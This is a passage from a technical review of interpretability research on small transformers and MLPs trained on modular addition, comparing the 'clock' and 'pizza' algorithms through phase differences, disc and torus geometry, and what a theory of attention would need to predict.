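Depth mainly affected how often clean circles appeared. An embedding counted as circular if its four main directions were, on average, at least 99.5% pure waves. 34% of one-layer transformers were circular, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. However, an embedding made entirely of waves can fail this test, because the main directions can mix two frequencies that are equally strong. The percentages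 therefore do not show how many networks lacked Fourier features.

One of their side experiments used networks with one hidden layer and no attention. When the input was the sum of the two embedding vectors, the network behaved much like the constant-attention transformers. When the two vectors were concatenated instead, distance irrelevance was very high, in the range typical of clocks, so attention is not necessary for clock-like logits.

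### Pizzas that repair themselves

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the hidden layer of a constant-attention transformer doubles the angle. Its neurons have the usual pattern for shared input weights, with an output phase twice the input phase φ and phases spread roughly evenly around the circle. Leaving out the pizza factor, the sum over neurons then approximates an integral over a full turn:

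∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under the curve. In the study's main network, which used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 at p = 59, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. An upper limit on the error, calculated from the weights alone without running the network on every input, was much looser, at 48% to 70%. Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron.

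However, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that passes through the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

The difference comes from a weak second frequency in each neuron. In about 84% of neurons across all the networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. This component passes through the linear half of ReLU and adds a multiple of

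−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

to the logits. When the two numbers are almost opposite, cos(ω(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term supports the right answer exactly where the pizza is weakest. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, a companion with half the strength of the pizza raises the factor from 0.223 to 0.673. Over all possible differences, the factor then stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of running from 0 to 1.

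Zhong and colleagues had found the same companions in their constant-attention transformer, where removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They suggest that weight decay prunes the companions late in training. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2 and trained for half as long, which may be why the companions had a larger effect in their networks.

The theory of early training does not explain this repair. In the calculation by He and colleagues, a ReLU neuron with pure waves gets no push toward the doubled frequency in its input weights. The companions may develop later, once the network gets most pairs right and the remaining errors come from nearly opposite pairs.

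### What the phases decide

The maximum-margin theorem applies to a network without attention, so it cannot predict when attention will multiply waves. The clock and pizza methods start from the same waves, so finding these waves in the embedding does not reveal which one the network uses. But the formulas for a quadratic network show how clock-like and pizza-like logits can arise from the same kind of neuron.

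Take a squaring neuron with one frequency, amplitudes of 1 and aligned phases. Alignment fixes the output phase at φᵤ + φᵥ but leaves the difference between the input phases, δ = φᵤ − φᵥ, free. The neuron's summed input is

u(a) + v(b) = 2 cos((ω(a − b) + δ)/2) · cos((ω(a + b) + φᵤ + φᵥ)/2).

Now square this, multiply by w(c), and average over many neurons with the same δ whose phase sums φᵤ + φᵥ cover the circle evenly. Everything cancels except

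cos²((ω(a − b) + δ)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

If every neuron has the same phase for both inputs, δ is 0 and the logits are

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is the pizza formula with its factor squared. A ReLU layer with evenly spread phases gives the factor to the first power instead, because the absolute value does not square it.

If the two input phases are independent, δ takes every value equally often. The average of cos² is then ½, whatever a − b is, and the logits are

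½ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

as in a clock. Full independence is more than the network needs. If half the neurons have δ = 0 and the other half have δ equal to half a turn, their factors are cos² and sin², which add up to 1. The eight-neuron construction of Morwani and colleagues works this way. Between the two extremes, the factor is ½(1 + R cos(ω(a − b))), where R is the average of cos δ, provided δ is spread symmetrically around zero. A network can therefore lie anywhere between a clock and a pizza.

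The squared factor also produces the false peaks that He and colleagues found in networks with shared input weights. Since cos²(x/2) = ½ + ½ cos x, the logits for shared phases are

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c)).

The second and third terms are cosine scores for the wrong answers 2a and 2b. He and colleagues call the sum over all frequencies a "flawed indicator", because an ideal indicator would have a spike only at the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the logits are:

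| Candidate c | Independent phases | Shared phases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (right answer) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 (2 × 5) | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 (2 × 4) | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0, 4, 5 and 6 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The right answer leads by p/4 with independent phases and by only p/8 with shared ones, unless a = b, when all three spikes coincide. He et al. proved that a network with shared phases can still give the right answer a probability as close to 1 as desired if its weights are large enough.

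The margin therefore favors phase differences that cancel, but the average lead does not. Gradient descent increases the average lead while the weights are small, and this lead is exactly p/4 in both networks because the larger lead on pairs with a = b offsets the false peaks elsewhere. Early training therefore aligns the phase sum with the output phase but does not push δ toward any particular value.

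The outcome then depends on how the network receives its inputs. Shared input weights force δ to be 0. With one-hot inputs and separate weights, neurons start from independent random phases and at first train independently, so δ varies from neuron to neuron. Embeddings complicate this because all the neurons take their input from the same few circles. When Zhong and colleagues gave the two inputs separate embeddings in their transformers, pizzas still appeared. In one transformer, the two circles were slightly misaligned, and the strongest logits shifted to pairs with a different value of a − b. The formula predicts this shift if all the neurons on a circle have the same nonzero δ. Clock-like logits require δ to differ between neurons, which separate weights alone do not guarantee.

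### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues from the same phases that the clock and the pizza are not separate algorithms. Its theorem concerns a group of first-layer neurons with one frequency, each with a summed input that is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Every pair (a, b) then corresponds to one point, whose coordinates are the summed inputs of all the neurons in the group. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, all these points lie in a plane, at the positions

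(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb).

They form a disc, the pizza's midpoints at twice the size. If the phases vary independently, the points need four dimensions:

(cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb, sin ωb).

This is a torus, the product of one circle for a and another for b. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth projects the torus onto the disc.

The experiments covered four architectures at p = 59: a transformer with constant attention, a transformer with trained attention, a network without attention that added the embedding vectors, and one that concatenated them. In examples of the first three, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's summed inputs, as expected for a disc. In the network with concatenated vectors, four directions explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus. The two transformers in this test, including a clock, came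 from Zhong and colleagues' published models.

For a larger comparison, the researchers trained 703 networks of each type. (The appendix gives this number per architecture, while the main text gives it as the total.) They recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most, after rescaling the numbers so that its frequency was 1. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions:

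| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and trained attention | 0.034 |
| Added vectors and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Added vectors and trained attention | 0.124 |
| Joined vectors and trained attention | 0.172 |
| Joined vectors and constant attention | 0.199 |
| Joined and added vectors | 0.289 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but the one between the two transformers is by far the smallest.

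The researchers also trained each model from 100 random starts and counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in the shapes formed by the neurons' inputs. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. In the first layer, the shapes were mostly discs in the transformers and in the networks that added their vectors, and mostly tori in the networks that joined their vectors. In later layers and in the logits, the shapes in all four types of model moved toward a circle. Some shapes in the logits were still classed as discs, but the ones the researchers checked by hand were circles with a hole too small for the method to detect.

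The paper's hypothesis is that all four architectures approximate one map from the torus to the circle,

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

and differ only in the intermediate shapes. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, add that both transformers contain both patterns, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and the logits.

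### A difference that moves but does not disappear

These results are strong evidence that trained attention does not give the first hidden layer a completely different circuit, but they do not show that the two kinds of transformer compute their answers the same way.

The theorem excludes the clock by assuming a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which contains no product of the two. The argument therefore depends on how well this form fits trained networks. McCracken and colleagues found that it fits the first layers of transformers very well. But the appendix of *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that some first-layer neurons under trained attention also contain a wave in a + b, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity.

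A weak component can still change the output. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the main frequency explained over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs, yet the remainder turned pizza logits into nearly clock-like ones. So we can't conclude that a clock's logits come from a pizza just because two directions explain 99% of the variance in its first layer.

The older measurements still partly separate the two transformers. Over all 59³ triples, the discrepancy between constant and trained attention was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper classifies as very strong, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. Neither measurement could classify every network correctly, and the transformers with trained attention ranged widely between the two types without attention.

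The shared map is weak evidence of which method a network uses, because its formula is the clock's rule for adding angles. Any network that places numbers on circles and gets every sum right has to approximate that map in some form. The disc and the torus are more informative because they show what a network has discarded before the first activation function. The disc puts pairs of nearly opposite numbers close together around its center even when their answers differ, while the torus keeps those pairs apart.

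The training settings also differed. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while the later study's networks with trained attention had a penalty of 0.000025 and up to twice as many hidden neurons. The later study trained each architecture with one group of settings, so it did not test whether the boundary Zhong and colleagues found moves with attention rate and width.

The clearest contrast in these experiments is between a network that adds the embedding vectors and one that concatenates them, neither of which has attention. The important difference between them is how much δ varies between neurons. Transformers can also differ in how much attention multiplies the inputs before the hidden layer. Classifying networks as clocks or pizzas combines these two properties into one label.

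### What a theory of attention would have to predict

Current theories of training, including *Alternating Gradient Flows* and the more recent one by Wang and colleagues, describe networks without attention and leave both questions open. The margin results also do not apply directly, because they require a homogeneous network, and the softmax that turns attention scores into weights makes the network non-homogeneous.

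A theory would first need growth equations for the attention scores, like those for the amplitudes and phases of a hidden neuron. If the scores start near zero, attention starts out almost constant, so a transformer should begin as a pizza and become a clock only if the scores grow fast enough. In one observation that fits this account, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a transformer with full attention and then gradually disappear. The equations would have to show under what conditions the scores outgrow the hidden layer's own solution before training stops.

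They would also have to predict how δ varies when neurons share an embedding. The small-weight theories rely on neurons being independent, but neurons that share an embedding are not, because a change in the embedding affects the inputs of every neuron at once.

A theory could be tested directly on the boundary between pizzas and clocks. It would need to predict the attention rate at which networks switch between the two and explain why that rate rises almost linearly with width, without fitting constants to the runs it is meant to explain. A transformer of width 1,024 with full attention becomes a pizza only in some runs, so the theory would have to predict the probability of each outcome.
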